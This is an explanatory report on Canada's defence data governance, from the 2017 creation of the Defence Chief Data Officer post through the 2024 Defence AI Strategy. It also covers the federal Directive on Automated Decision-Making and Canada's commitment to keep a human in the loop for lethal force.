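# Canada's Defence Chief Data Officer and the 2024 Defence AI Strategy

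## The Chief Data Officer and the 2019 Data Strategy

Canada's Defence Chief Data Officer (Defence CDO) is responsible for how the country's armed forces and its civilian defence ministry govern, share and use data. The post dates from 2017 and the first Data Strategy from 2019. An Artificial Intelligence Strategy followed in March 2024 and aims to make the organisation "AI-enabled" by 2030. It relies on the earlier data work because building useful models requires records that people can find and trust.

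The Department of National Defence (DND) and the Canadian Armed Forces (CAF) are legally separate but share a headquarters. DND is the civilian ministry, under a Deputy Minister, and the CAF are the military, under the Chief of the Defence Staff. Together they are called DND/CAF, or the Defence Team. Their top-level branches are called Level 1 organisations, or L1s, and the leader of each reports to one head or to both. The navy, army and air force are L1s, and so are the branches for finance, equipment and civilian staff. L1s vary a lot in size. The Department of National Defence's *Overview of Level 1 Organizational Mandates and Priorities* lists about 545 employees in the finance branch, compared with 5,007 in the branch that buys and supports equipment, which has a budget of $13.5 billion. Each L1 has come to treat the data it collects as its own.

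That habit is much of the reason for wanting a chief data officer. In their *Foreword* to the Data Strategy, Thomas and Vance (2019), then Deputy Minister and Chief of the Defence Staff, pointed out that ships, vehicles and aircraft had become "data platforms" and warned that a force that ignored its data could face better-informed opponents. The Canadian Armed Forces later made the same case in their Digital Campaign Plan, citing the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, in which sensors, drones and long-range artillery worked together to lethal effect against static forces. The everyday case is less dramatic but probably larger. The Department of National Defence counts spare-part shortages, prescriptions, bridge classifications and satellite images among its data.

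### Who has held the office

The Deputy Minister and the Chief of the Defence Staff created the post in July 2017, in a joint directive on analytics. The department did not set up an L1 for the subject until July 2018, under an Assistant Deputy Minister (Data, Innovation, Analytics), or ADM(DIA). Vice-Admiral Ron Lloyd seems to have filled the post in the meantime. According to *Ron Lloyd*, a biographical note from the Canadian Global Affairs Institute, he was the first Chief Data Officer "for a full year" while he also commanded the navy, which would fit the year before July 2018.

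Stephen Burt, who came from the military's intelligence command, led the new branch from that July. It was small, with 100 people in August 2021 and a budget of about $16 million, plus about $55 million for projects across Defence, according to the Department of National Defence's briefing sheet *Assistant Deputy Minister (Data, Innovation, Analytics)*. In the department's *The first year of the Defence Data Strategy* (2020), the branch counts 52 reports, dashboards and models and 66 training sessions since 2018. These figures don't measure whether any commander made a different decision as a result.

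It is unclear whether Burt personally held the CDO title. Thomas and Vance described the Defence CDO as a partner of the Defence Chief Information Officer, an assistant deputy minister, which suggests someone of Burt's rank. But the Department of National Defence's *DND/CAF Data Governance Framework* lists the CDO as a director general inside Burt's branch, one level below Burt. The safest reading is that the ADM(DIA) branch held the role and that the title was not always attached to the same position.

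According to GCcollab, a federal wiki, Burt left in March 2022 to become Chief Data Officer for the whole federal government at the Treasury Board Secretariat, the central agency that sets management rules for departments. On 6 December 2022, Bill Matthews merged all of Burt's former branch with a directorate for knowledge and information management, according to the Department of National Defence's *Message from the Deputy Minister regarding the Digital Transformation Office* (2022). The resulting Digital Transformation Office had a wider remit, and Matthews wanted it to stop L1s from going digital "in stovepipes".

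That office lasted less than 17 months. On 1 May 2024, Matthews and General Wayne Eyre, then Chief of the Defence Staff, merged it with the Chief Information Officer Group to form the Digital Services Group (DSG). The Department of National Defence's *DM/CDS Announcement of the Digital Services Group (DSG)* (2024) named Ross Ermel, a civilian and former army officer, Defence Chief *Digital* Officer and head of the group. Major-General Christopher Zimmer, reporting to Ermel, became Chief Digital Transformation and Defence Chief *Data* Officer. The Department of National Defence's *Acting Chief of the Defence Staff announces the 2021 Canadian Armed Forces* (2021), a notice of senior appointments, had earlier named Zimmer chief of staff of the old data branch.

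The title has since passed to Major-General J.P. Thibert. The Department of National Defence's *General Officers and Flag Officers* page, which includes figures from May 2026, lists Thibert as Defence Chief Data Officer but gives no starting date. It also lists a chief of staff to an Assistant Deputy Minister (Information Management), a title the department dropped in 2022, so either the department has revived that title or parts of the list are out of date.

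In 2018, data had its own L1. After these mergers, the Defence CDO works inside a group of 4,265 employees with a $718 million budget, whose other responsibilities include cyber security and the department's main finance and supply software. This could give the CDO more influence over the systems that hold the data, or it could mean the office gets less of the leadership's attention.

### The 2019 strategy and its roadmap

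The department released the Data Strategy in September 2019. It covers all data in any format or repository, from combat operations to payroll, but leaves information management to a separate strategy under the Chief Information Officer. The Department of National Defence's *Data strategy* has four objectives:

- manage data as an asset of the whole enterprise, under formal governance;
- give everyone in the Defence Team the tools to reach the data they need;
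- teach people enough about data to make something useful of it;
- build a culture in which data inform every decision and each person answers for their part in managing them.

Four pillars match these objectives: data management, tools and environment, literacy and skills, and culture. For each, the department described a candid "current state" and a "future state". In the current state, data governance was informal and based on "ownership", data stores were not connected, and personnel could not critically assess data for quality or risk. Nobody yet expected decisions to draw on data, and when decisions did, people did not trust the data. In the future state, stewards replace owners, ordinary staff can search and analyse data for themselves, and people present unwelcome results without fear. One general or admiral interviewed for the strategy wanted "end-to-end digital" immediately and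 thought a ten-year wait was unacceptable.

The Department of National Defence's *High-level roadmap* breaks the pillars into 25 activities, each with a sponsor and a rough estimate of effort. ADM(DIA) sponsored 15 of them. The information management branch sponsored five, mostly technical ones such as securing and integrating data. The civilian and military personnel branches shared three, and the L1s in general sponsored the remaining two. The first four activities were data governance, data quality, data policies and a definition of data literacy.

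The department's effort ratings look optimistic in hindsight. It rated "implement data governance" as low effort, but two years later, in the August 2021 briefing on Burt's branch, it described this work as a transition from "20 years of ungoverned enterprise data" that would need sustained support from senior executives and substantial changes to business processes.

The roadmap did not explain how any of this would happen. It left sequencing, dependencies and resource estimates to an implementation plan, and the Department of National Defence made the plan's timelines and milestones depend on the budget. In August 2021, nearly two years after the strategy, the department was still developing the plan. A September 2021 slide from Public Sector Network (2021), which runs events for public servants, includes a "Data Strategy Implementation Plan (DSIP)" in a chart of Defence data policies.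 The slide is evidence that the plan had a title, but not that the department had set or met any milestones.

The strategy falls under *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, the defence policy of June 2017, which tied Canada's tactical advantage to the ability to handle large quantities of data. *Our North, Strong and Free* replaced that policy in 2024, and the announcement of the DSG cites its priorities for digital transformation. The CAF's Pan-Domain Force Employment Concept calls for using sea, land, air, space, cyber and information forces together, which is hard to do if each keeps its own picture of events. The governance framework lists "Pan-domain Command and Control" as a separate category of data. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2023–2026 Data Strategy for the Federal Public Service* (2023) sets similar goals for every department: better governance, investment in talent and a more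 collaborative culture. Defence had already had a chief data officer for years when the secretariat finished defining the responsibilities of departmental chief data officers in the second year of the federal strategy (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Annual Report on the 2023–2026 Data Strategy for the Federal Public Service*).

### Who decides what

The Data Governance Framework is meant to settle who shares what data with whom, which a strategy alone does not do. The department listed the framework among its accomplishments for 2020, although the 2021 briefing still referred to "creating" one. The framework was intended to move Defence from "need to know" to "need to share". Each L1 would look after its data on everyone's behalf instead of owning it.

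The framework sorts data by subject into domains, such as Finance, Military Personnel, or Conduct and Culture. It then gives people roles:

| Role | Who holds it | What the holder does |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Data Officer | A director general within ADM(DIA) | Takes up disputes that cross L1s; proposes a solution or sends the dispute higher |
| Data Governor | An L1's representative on the senior data committees | Starts the work in the L1 and sees that it has a Data Officer |
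| Data Officer | A director in each L1 | Answers for the L1's data; appoints Domain Stewards; negotiates with other L1s |
| Data Domain Steward | An expert on one domain within one L1 | Runs a working group at least monthly; oversees standards, quality and privacy |
| Data Steward | Someone who already handles the data regularly | Checks quality, fixes errors and reports problems |
| Data Custodian | Technical staff | Controls access, links systems and keeps changes open to audit |

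Each domain also has a Data Advisor, who is outside this chain. Despite the title, the Data Advisor has authority to write the domain's policies and standards for all of DND/CAF.

A Domain Steward who cannot settle a disagreement takes it to the Data Officer, who can raise it in a working group of Data Officers from across Defence. If the group cannot resolve it, the Chief Data Officer (CDO) reviews the matter and may pass it to a committee of directors general or to the Defence Data Management Board. ADM(DIA) chaired the board, and its voting members included the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff and the heads of finance and information management. The CDO is mainly a broker, because nothing in the role's description lets the holder impose a settlement on an L1 that refuses one.

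The department wanted to add the framework's roles to existing jobs where it could, to limit the need for new staff. For many stewards, stewardship is therefore an extra duty that competes with the immediate priorities of their own L1.

A standing order gives these arrangements some force. Defence Administrative Orders and Directives (DAODs) bind the Defence Team, and the Department of National Defence's *DAOD 6500-0, Data Management and Analytics* (2021) is a directive for civilian employees and an order for CAF members. Burt's branch issued it on 5 November 2021 with 13 requirements, some of which an auditor could check. DND and the CAF must maintain an enterprise data model (a common map of what data exist and how they relate), enter accurate data promptly, store data in accredited repositories, follow retention rules, and protect privacy under the Privacy Act. They must also reduce duplication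 and keep data compatible with those of NATO and other allies. Other requirements are closer to aspirations, such as creating a culture that uses data in all decisions.

The order has limits. Under "Consequences", it lists no penalties, only a warning that the expected results may not follow if people do not carry out the requirements. It also leaves authority over data from defence intelligence programs, including deployed operations, with the Chief of Defence Intelligence, so the data branch does not control some of the most valuable military data. The online version, last modified in December 2024, still assigns the central powers to ADM(DIA), two years after that branch disappeared. The DSG inherited the branch's mandate and presumably its powers, but the order does not identify who holds them today. The Department of National Defence's *Evaluation of Using Data as a Strategic Asset*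 (2023) had already found governance "incoherent and spread across several organizations".

### A worked example: records of professional conduct

In April 2021 the data and information management branches were asked to identify and integrate Defence's data on professional conduct. They found 31 data assets, such as databases and spreadsheets, in 15 L1s, under more than 50 policies and laws. Definitions of conduct varied, and data quality was uneven. The systems did not work together and had not been designed for reporting across Defence.

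The Chief of the Defence Staff might ask a seemingly simple question, such as how many harassment complaints are open today. The 2021 briefing does not discuss this example, but the framework's rules show who would have to do what to answer it.

The committee of directors general first decides which L1 takes responsibility for the Conduct and Culture domain. The obvious candidate is the branch of the Chief Professional Conduct and Culture, which was already helping the data branch choose priority uses. The committee also makes sure that the domain has a Data Advisor, who then has to settle definitions, such as whether an informal report to a supervisor counts as a complaint and whether a case closes when the investigation ends or when the appeal does. Until someone settles these, adding up the 31 sources will produce a wrong total.

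The next level is made up of 15 Data Officers, one for each L1. Each has to list the L1's conduct records, document the local rules and security classifications, and agree with the other Data Officers on who may use which data. Their Domain Stewards match local categories to the common definition and check that each use of personal information is lawful. Data Stewards clean the entries, presumably including single incidents recorded in two systems under different file numbers. Custodians build the connection and restrict access to it. If an L1 refuses to hand over its files or rejects the definition, the dispute goes to the Chief Data Officer, who can propose a compromise or refer it to the board.

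The 50-odd policies and laws are the hardest part. Where two internal policies conflict, the department can rewrite them, a task the 2019 roadmap gave to ADM(DIA) and rated as high effort. But under the Privacy Act, DND/CAF may use or disclose personal information only for permitted purposes or with the person's consent, and no steward, governor or Chief Data Officer can waive that requirement. For some of the 31 assets, the law may allow the department to share only totals, with the underlying files staying where they are.

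## What the 2024 AI Strategy says

DND/CAF released its first AI Strategy on 7 March 2024. In *DM/CDS Message*, Matthews and Eyre (2024) told staff that AI would help rebuild the CAF, develop new capabilities and keep Canadian forces able to operate and share information with allies. They added that none of this would work without better data and information management.

The Department of National Defence (2024) aims to be "AI-enabled" by 2030. In operations, this means having an advantage over adversaries and systems that work with those of allies. In administration, it means making better use of public money. The strategy does not define "AI-enabled" in a way that anyone could test, so fair-minded observers could disagree in 2030 about whether the department had met its goal.

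Much of the urgency comes from allies. Matthews and Eyre worried that allied forces would soon sense, decide and act at a pace possible only with AI, and that a Canadian force without AI would lose its "credibility and relevance". The department also expected AI to help modernise NORAD, the joint Canadian-American command that defends the continent's airspace. It wanted both interoperability and "technological parity" with allies, but interoperability looks far more realistic given US spending. In The Ploughshares Monitor (2026), the researcher Branka Marijan reports that the budget of the Pentagon office overseeing drone warfare is set to rise from $226 million in 2026 to $54 billion in 2027.

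The department wrote that DND/CAF was "not yet positioned to adopt and take advantage of AI". Each command and service worked on AI separately, a few groups had expertise while others had little, and there was no roadmap to coordinate investment. Much of this repeats the 2019 diagnosis of Defence data. Nearly five years later, the department still described data as scattered and data owners as unwilling to share.

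### Which AI the strategy covers

The department defined AI as a computer's ability to do things normally associated with human cognition, such as reasoning, learning and self-improvement. Its examples included facial recognition, supply-chain planning, virtual wargames and route-finding for bomb-disposal robots. It described even the most advanced AI of the day as "narrow AI", meaning tools for specific tasks such as classifying things or spotting anomalies. It excluded general AI, which could do any cognitive task at least as well as a human, from the strategy's scope because experts disagreed about when or whether anyone would build it.

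That was a weak reason even in 2024, since disagreement about when something will arrive is usually a reason to plan for several dates. The description of narrow AI is also out of date. In a chart comparing human and artificial intelligence, the department listed among AI's weaknesses that it cannot learn across problems, use facts from outside its training data or understand language. In 2026 a single commercial model can write software, interpret images, prove new theorems and look up facts outside its training data. It can also work for hours as an agent, planning its own steps and operating other programs. People still disagree about whether it "understands" anything, but an officer who relied on the chart would badly underestimate what it can do.

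These models don't yet match people at every cognitive task, so they fall short of the department's definition of general AI, but they are much broader than what it defines as narrow AI. The strategy excludes general AI but still covers generative AI, including large language models, as a branch of machine learning. It has no plan for systems that keep getting more general.

In *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, a contributor alongside da Mota (2026), thinks such a plan is overdue. He argues that the usual objection, that Canada won't build general AI, gives the country more reason to shape the rules while it still can. He cites an exercise co-hosted by the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, which concluded that governments must prepare now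 for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. Devlen was criticising the national AI strategy of June 2026, but his argument applies at least as well to the defence strategy.

### The six guiding principles

The department adopted six principles for its AI work up to 2030. They are general, but following each one would change something in practice.

1. Put the data and technology in place. The department has to carry out the Data Strategy, invest in secure cloud computing, and give money and staff to a secure space for building AI applications. Data stewardship would become a condition of AI projects, where before it was easy to put off.
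2. Manage change actively. This includes winning over sceptics by showing what AI is good for and paying to expand projects that work. A successful trial would then have a route into daily use.
3. Treat AI as a means of solving a problem. Teams should choose it only where they can reasonably expect better results than from existing methods. Followed strictly, this would stop some projects, because a team would first have to show how well the current method performs.
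4. Use AI to augment people, not replace them. The amount of human involvement depends on the risk: software that sorts routine documents might need very little, while uses involving lethal force must always keep a human in the loop.
5. Adopt the processes that AI demands. The department wants to treat software as a military capability as much as hardware, and to buy, test and update it over months instead of decades. A purchase would no longer end at delivery.
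6. Match investments to priorities. Money should go first to priority missions and build on Canadian strengths, and the estimates should include hidden costs such as data and computing. Some cheap-looking projects would turn out to be expensive.

The first principle probably matters most, because the other five achieve little if the data are poor. Salt's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence* (2025) also treats data quality as central to any discussion of military AI in Canada, pointing to the new destroyers, F-35s, drones and sensors the CAF are acquiring.

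### Fielding AI and the planned AI Centre

The department divides the work into five lines of effort. The first is about getting AI into use. Modern sensors already produce more data than human analysts can process, and the department admitted that it was "only beginning to identify" which AI capabilities it needed. It promised an AI Centre, an assessment of its current maturity in AI, options for governance, and a set of standards and checklists for projects. The first of these standards and checklists would help staff evaluate AI for operations. Others would help them decide whether a problem suits AI at all, or assess risks to privacy, safety and human rights.

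Some defence uses of AI may fall outside the Treasury Board's policies. Where no law or policy applies, the department expects the L1s to develop guidance together. This is a demanding task for branches that the department describes as working separately.

The department refers readers to an "Annex A" for a fuller list of areas where it might field AI, but it does not appear to have published one. The table of contents lists no annex, and the PDF ends with the conclusion on page 27. The federal catalogue entry for the document, Department of National Defence (2024), also gives its length as 27 pages, so the file doesn't seem to be missing any. The web edition, the Department of National Defence's *Line of Effort 1*, is dated four days after the launch and omits the sentence about the annex. The public therefore has the general priorities, such as military operations and rebuilding the CAF,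 but not the more detailed list.

The strategy's most concrete promise is the AI Centre. The department modelled it on three allied centres: the US Joint AI Center, which it dates to 2018, an Australian centre from the same year, and a British one launched in April 2022. All three were meant to speed up experiments and spread the successful ones across their defence organisations. The American centre was also meant to carry out a US defence AI strategy, which was published years before Canada's.

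The American example was out of date by the launch. In 2022 the Pentagon had absorbed the Joint AI Center into a larger Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also handles data. The department also dated all three centres to "within the last five years", but 2018 was more than five years before March 2024. The passage may have survived from an earlier draft. Engen, who studies AI and the human side of war, used one for a 2023 review of Canadian defence AI.

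Canada's arrangement has since become similar to the American one. In summer 2024, the Department of National Defence set up its AI Centre inside the Digital Services Group, which is also responsible for data, according to the department's *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026).

The planned Canadian centre would support local AI teams, build applications that several branches could share, and help create a common store of data and techniques. It would also advise on policy, ethics, procurement and training, work with allies on standards, and deal with universities, companies and review bodies. The department gave no budget or staff numbers for this work. In *The CAF and AI*, written for *Canadian Naval Review* within a week of the launch, Griffiths (2024) called the decision to copy the allied centres "better late than never". She found the strategy worth reading but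 suspected that Canada had already missed the chance to keep up with its allies.

### Changing how the department works

The second line of effort, change management, is about habits and incentives. The Department of National Defence wrote that its spending, structures and processes had evolved around military hardware, which made it hard to buy AI or develop it with others. It also wrote that traditional leadership rewarded conformity over innovation.

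In the strategy, the department promised to move decisions about AI to the lowest appropriate level, so that a unit with a specific problem could try its own solution. It would look at how promotions and recognition could encourage people to experiment, and create protected settings where no one is blamed for early failures. New projects would include the costs of data, digital systems and staff from the start, and the department would check whether older equipment needed AI added. It would also identify the main obstacles to buying, testing and certifying AI, and give governance bodies the authority to reduce them.

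This is in tension with the first line of effort, since the department complained that every command was pursuing AI separately and then proposed to give local leaders more freedom to do so. Under the strategy, those leaders would choose from adoption processes written by the AI Centre. This could work, since a unit might build its own tool while using the same tests and data standards as everyone else. But the centre would have to produce those processes before local projects multiply, and it would need some way to stop units that ignore them, which the strategy does not provide.

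### Ethics, safety and trust

The third line of effort covers responsible AI. The department wants its use of AI to be "ethical, inclusive, legal, safe, and trusted". It reasons that Canadians have to consent to how the CAF use force, and that troops won't rely on tools they consider unsafe. The strategy also lists ways AI can go wrong in defence, including biased decisions that nobody can audit, leaks of classified information and manipulation by an adversary.

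The Department of National Defence's *Line of Effort 3* also sets some requirements. Teams must justify and document any decision to use AI in support of human judgement. They must ensure that people can trace and explain the final decisions, and everyone involved must know their role and authority. Ethical and security concerns must get the same attention as technical ones, from a system's design to its retirement. New systems must comply with Canadian and international law, federal policies such as the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and military instruments such as the rules of engagement.

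The strategy's wording on explainability is inconsistent. In the guiding principles, the department asks for explainable decisions only "where possible", but under this line of effort it requires mechanisms to ensure them. This matters for modern machine learning because even the developers of a large neural network often can't explain a particular output. Many systems would therefore fail the requirement if it were read strictly, though a loose reading might exclude hardly any.

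The strategy doesn't contain ethics principles or a framework for judging risk. The department left both to the AI Centre, along with the operating practices for applying them day to day. It observed that many organisations had written AI ethics principles but most had failed to explain how to put them into practice. That is a fair criticism, but the department had not yet written its own principles.

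Suppose an air force team wants software that ranks satellite images by how likely they are to show a missile launcher. The strategy requires the team to document its reasons, keep a record that lets someone trace a later decision, and name the people responsible. It doesn't specify what error rate is acceptable or how many of the low-ranked images an analyst still has to check. Both depend on the missing framework, which is supposed to set the level of human involvement according to risk.

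Such a framework would also have to address how using AI affects the analyst over time. Da Mota warns that AI in military decisions can weaken the judgement it is meant to support, as skills fade and accountability becomes less clear. An analyst who has checked the software's rankings for three years may be worse at finding launchers without it, so keeping a person involved is only a limited safeguard.

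### Talent and training

In the strategy, the Department of National Defence reported low data literacy overall and a shortage of people who know AI. It also acknowledged that the CAF often fail to use the specialists they have. Members described specialising in AI and related fields as "career limiting" because they had to choose between staying in their technical field and following a path that led to promotion. Some left or transferred to the reserves as a result. The department didn't say how many people this involved.

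The department promised to review the skills it needs, in both technical jobs and supporting ones such as law and procurement. It would then identify the most urgent training and either develop or buy courses. It noted that plenty of good AI training was already free or cheap, but that staff would need permission to take it during working hours and chances to use the skills afterwards, or they would lose them.

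The strategy's commitments on careers are weaker. The department said it would "explore" exchanges with industry and universities, technical reserves and ways to hire people above entry level, and that it needed to review career paths. Members had complained about promotion, and none of this guarantees that a captain who spends ten years on machine learning can become a colonel. The review of promotions, which the strategy lists under change management, may help them more than any of the measures listed under talent.

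### Partnerships

The most advanced AI now comes from companies, universities and open-source developers, so the department has to get much of what it needs from outside. But foreign states target these partners for espionage, and a compromised supplier could make Canada's own systems vulnerable. The fifth line of effort therefore combines more cooperation with more security. The department promised closer work with allies, simpler procurement, shared datasets, staff exchanges with universities and more support for Canadian defence innovators. It also wanted the design of Canada's wider innovation system to take account of defence interests, including supply-chain security and export controls on sensitive technology.

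Two of the channels the department named are its own programs. Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) supports outside innovators who work on defence problems, and the department wanted to use it alongside newer methods such as hackathons and grand challenges. Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS) pays for outside research on defence policy. It was still doing so in 2026, when it supported Marijan's project on Canada as a middle power, including her article in The Ploughshares Monitor. The department also named the Technical Cooperation Program, through which Canada, as a full member, collaborates on defence science with the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States).

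Other international schemes also matter to these aims, although the strategy doesn't mention them. DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, is open to Canada as a NATO member. Canada has not yet joined the separate NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in such companies. According to the fund, the Finnish airship company Kelluu was one of 15 firms chosen from 2,600 applicants for DIANA's second phase, later received money from the fund, and is now expanding into Canada to monitor the Arctic. Canadian companies can't yet get money from the fund this way.

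A year after promising to join NATO's US$1 billion innovation fund, Canada still had not done so, according to The Logic's *Canada still outside US$1B NATO innovation fund*. In July 2026, the Prime Minister announced that Canada had agreed to open technical negotiations on joining a NATO Innovation Sub-Fund (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The trade magazine Vanguard expected those talks to finish before the end of 2026.

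Canada has also tried to join the second pillar of AUKUS, a security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pillar II aims to deliver advanced military technology in the near term, an official said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026). Bill Blair, then Canada's defence minister, said talks were under way, according to the South China Morning Post's *Canada in talks about joining expanded Aukus*. Australia's prime minister backed the bid in June 2025, according to Stratfor's *Australia, Canada* (2025). But the Australian Department of Defence still listed only the three founding countries when the partners announced Pillar II's first signature project on 30 May 2026. The project covers equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles.

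### What the department left for later

Apart from the 2030 date, the strategy has no numerical targets. None of the promised actions has its own deadline, and there is no overall budget. The Department of National Defence put most of the detail into four further pieces of work:

- an implementation directive that would assign responsibilities and timelines;
- an assessment of AI maturity, to provide a baseline for performance indicators;
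- a governance model, with a framework for who is accountable for what;
- a staged implementation plan with milestones and its own indicators.

The maturity assessment would make the 2030 goal testable. If the department knew, for example, how many AI systems each L1 used in 2024 and how well they worked, it could later show whether anything had improved. Without a baseline, it could call itself AI-enabled based on a few good projects.

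The department made the Digital Transformation Office responsible for the implementation plan and the governance model. Less than eight weeks after the launch, it merged that office into the Digital Services Group, which took over responsibility for the plan before it was written.

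## Rules and international positions on military AI

The 2024 strategy left the department's own ethics principles and risk framework for later, so most of the limits on the department's use of AI come from other sources. These limits are much more detailed for administrative decisions, such as hiring, than for weapons.

### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to about 97 federal institutions and has covered new systems since April 2020. It concerns administrative decisions, in which an official uses legal powers in a way that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a permit or appointing a public servant. A system is in scope even if it only gives the official a score or a summary and the official makes the decision. It doesn't have to involve AI, since a simple set of rules counts if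 it replaces someone's judgement. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats résumé-screening tools as in scope, but not spam filters or programs that only check an age limit in a regulation. Experiments are exempt until their outputs affect real people, which can happen as early as a pilot.

Before a system goes live, the assistant deputy minister responsible has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is an online questionnaire. Answers about the project, the algorithm, the decision and the data add up to a risk score, which strong enough safeguards reduce by 15%. The final score, as a share of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. The duties increase with the level, and in spring 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive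 on Automated Decision-Making* set them as follows:

| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Must a person make the final decision? | Outside expert review | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | No | None | None | None |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | No | At least one expert | Documentation | None |
| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | Yes | At least one expert | Documentation and courses | Deputy head |
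| IV | Very high; irreversible | Yes | At least two experts | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must also test the data and model for bias before launch, monitor the results, tell people how to challenge a decision and publish information on how well the system works. If a department doesn't comply, the Treasury Board can take any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. This power is vague but stronger than Defence's own order on data, which lists no penalties. In autumn 2024, the secretariat proposed further changes in its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, so the current duties may differ in detail.

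### How much of Defence it covers

The Directive binds DND, which is a department under the Financial Administration Act, but not the CAF, which are not a department under the Act. This division is awkward because the two share many systems.

An earlier review extended the Directive to internal matters such as hiring, performance management and security screening, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. If DND used software to shortlist applicants for civilian supply analyst jobs, it would therefore have to assess the tool, publish the result and test for bias. A tool assessed at Level II could reject applicants by itself, but at Level III a person would have to make the final decision. If the CAF used the same tool to sort recruits, the Directive probably wouldn't apply, although a rejection would matter just as much to the applicant.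 The AI Strategy promises that new systems will comply with the Directive, which may narrow this gap in practice, but a departmental strategy can't extend the Directive's legal reach.

National security systems are also outside the Directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021) wrote this exclusion into the Directive itself, but it now comes from the Policy on Service and Digital. The secretariat describes its approach to these systems as "evolving" and asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow every requirement they can without harming national security. A department might, for example, withhold sensitive details from a published assessment but still test for bias. Departments can decline this advice. Security screening of employees is in scope, but the software that does it may well count as a national security system.

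The Treasury Board's rules are much less likely to apply to a targeting aid. Suppose the air force buys the image-ranking software described earlier to help find missile launchers. The CAF would be the user, the software would almost certainly be a national security system, and choosing what to strike isn't an administrative decision about a client. Nobody would have to score the software, even though the Treasury Board reserves Level IV for decisions whose effects are often "irreversible and perpetual", which describes an air strike better than it describes most benefits decisions.

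The L1s are supposed to fill this gap with their own guidance. The Department of National Defence expected the gap to widen as AI developed faster than laws and policies. It also warned that AI-enabled information from allies would need extra attention to ensure its use complied with Canadian law.

*Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the most advanced AI models in operational use within 30 days of their public release. Ariga worries that allies who depend on American systems could end up using some that never passed the safeguards those allies publicly support.

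Outside review could catch some problems after the fact. The department promised to respond to guidance from the Privacy Commissioner, a committee of parliamentarians with security clearances, and the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog. These bodies can investigate and make recommendations, but they can't order the department to stop using a system.

### Other federal rules and strategies

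For chatbots and similar tools, the department also committed to following the Treasury Board's 2023 guide on generative AI. Under the guide, federal employees should keep their use fair, accountable, secure and transparent, learn the tools' limits, and use them only where they suit the task. They must not put protected or personal information into public tools. The guide isn't binding in the way the Directive is, but if an officer uses a chatbot to recommend an administrative decision, the Directive applies as well. Within Defence, the AI Centre is responsible for turning such advice into something staff can use.

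In June 2022, the federal government also introduced a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27. The act was mainly meant to regulate companies' "high-impact" systems, and it excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The act would not have regulated military AI directly, but it might have affected it indirectly by setting requirements for the commercial products of companies that sell to both Defence and civilian customers.

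An article on the legal site Just Security, *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, argues that Canada has binding AI governance even without that law, because the Directive requires the government to follow published criteria and reviewable procedures. The argument holds for hiring software at DND but not for targeting software in the CAF.

The national AI strategy of June 2026, AI for All, does little to fill the gap. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the federal government makes dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, an investment priority, in line with its Defence Industrial Strategy. It also promises $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body founded in 2024, which would track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models. Those evaluations could help Defence, which is likely to buy some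 of the same commercial models as other buyers. But a general evaluation won't show how often a model mistakes a farm truck for a missile launcher, and the institute has no power to approve or ban military systems.

Marijan argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* that AI for All largely treats AI as a domestic economic matter, while the United States and China treat it as a source of strategic power. She wants an AI foreign policy that covers export controls and the risks of military and dual-use systems, and that explains what "Canadian values" means when upholding them means giving something up. She also thinks Canada should discuss the riskiest military uses with rivals as well as friends, just as the Cold War powers talked to their rivals.

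The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, answers to the Minister of National Defence but isn't part of DND/CAF. Its 2025 AI strategy commits it to responsible and secure use, but its founding statute sets firmer limits. Whatever tools it uses, the CSE may not aim its own intelligence and cyber operations at Canadians or at anyone in Canada, and NSIRA reviews whether it complies. CSE specialists are also among the experts who may review other departments' Level IV systems under the Directive.

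### What "the human in the loop" means

Defence's clearest commitment on weapons, made in the AI Strategy, is that applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". The phrase usually means that the system can't complete an action until a person decides. The commitment therefore rules out a drone that finds, selects and attacks a target by itself. It also seems to rule out a looser arrangement, often called a human *on* the loop, in which the weapon attacks unless a person watching it steps in.

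It is less clear which action requires a human decision. An officer might approve every strike, or might approve a type of target and let drones search for examples for hours. A lawyer could describe either arrangement as having a human in the loop. The department also sets no minimum time for the decision. An officer with ten minutes and the original images can reject a bad recommendation, but will mostly approve what the system recommends when given ten seconds, with forty more recommendations waiting.

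Canada's Halifax-class frigates carry the Phalanx, a defensive gun that can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. The commitment may not apply to shooting down missiles, which kills nobody, but the gun can also fire at crewed aircraft. The department may not have thought of the Phalanx as AI. No navy is likely to give up this kind of defence, so there is presumably an unwritten exception, but its extent is unclear.

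The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This permits a weapon to select and attack targets on its own if someone used good judgement in deploying it. Canada's wording is stricter, but the American directive is far more detailed. It defines its terms and requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It also makes an explicit exception for supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden attack, which Canada's sentence does not address.

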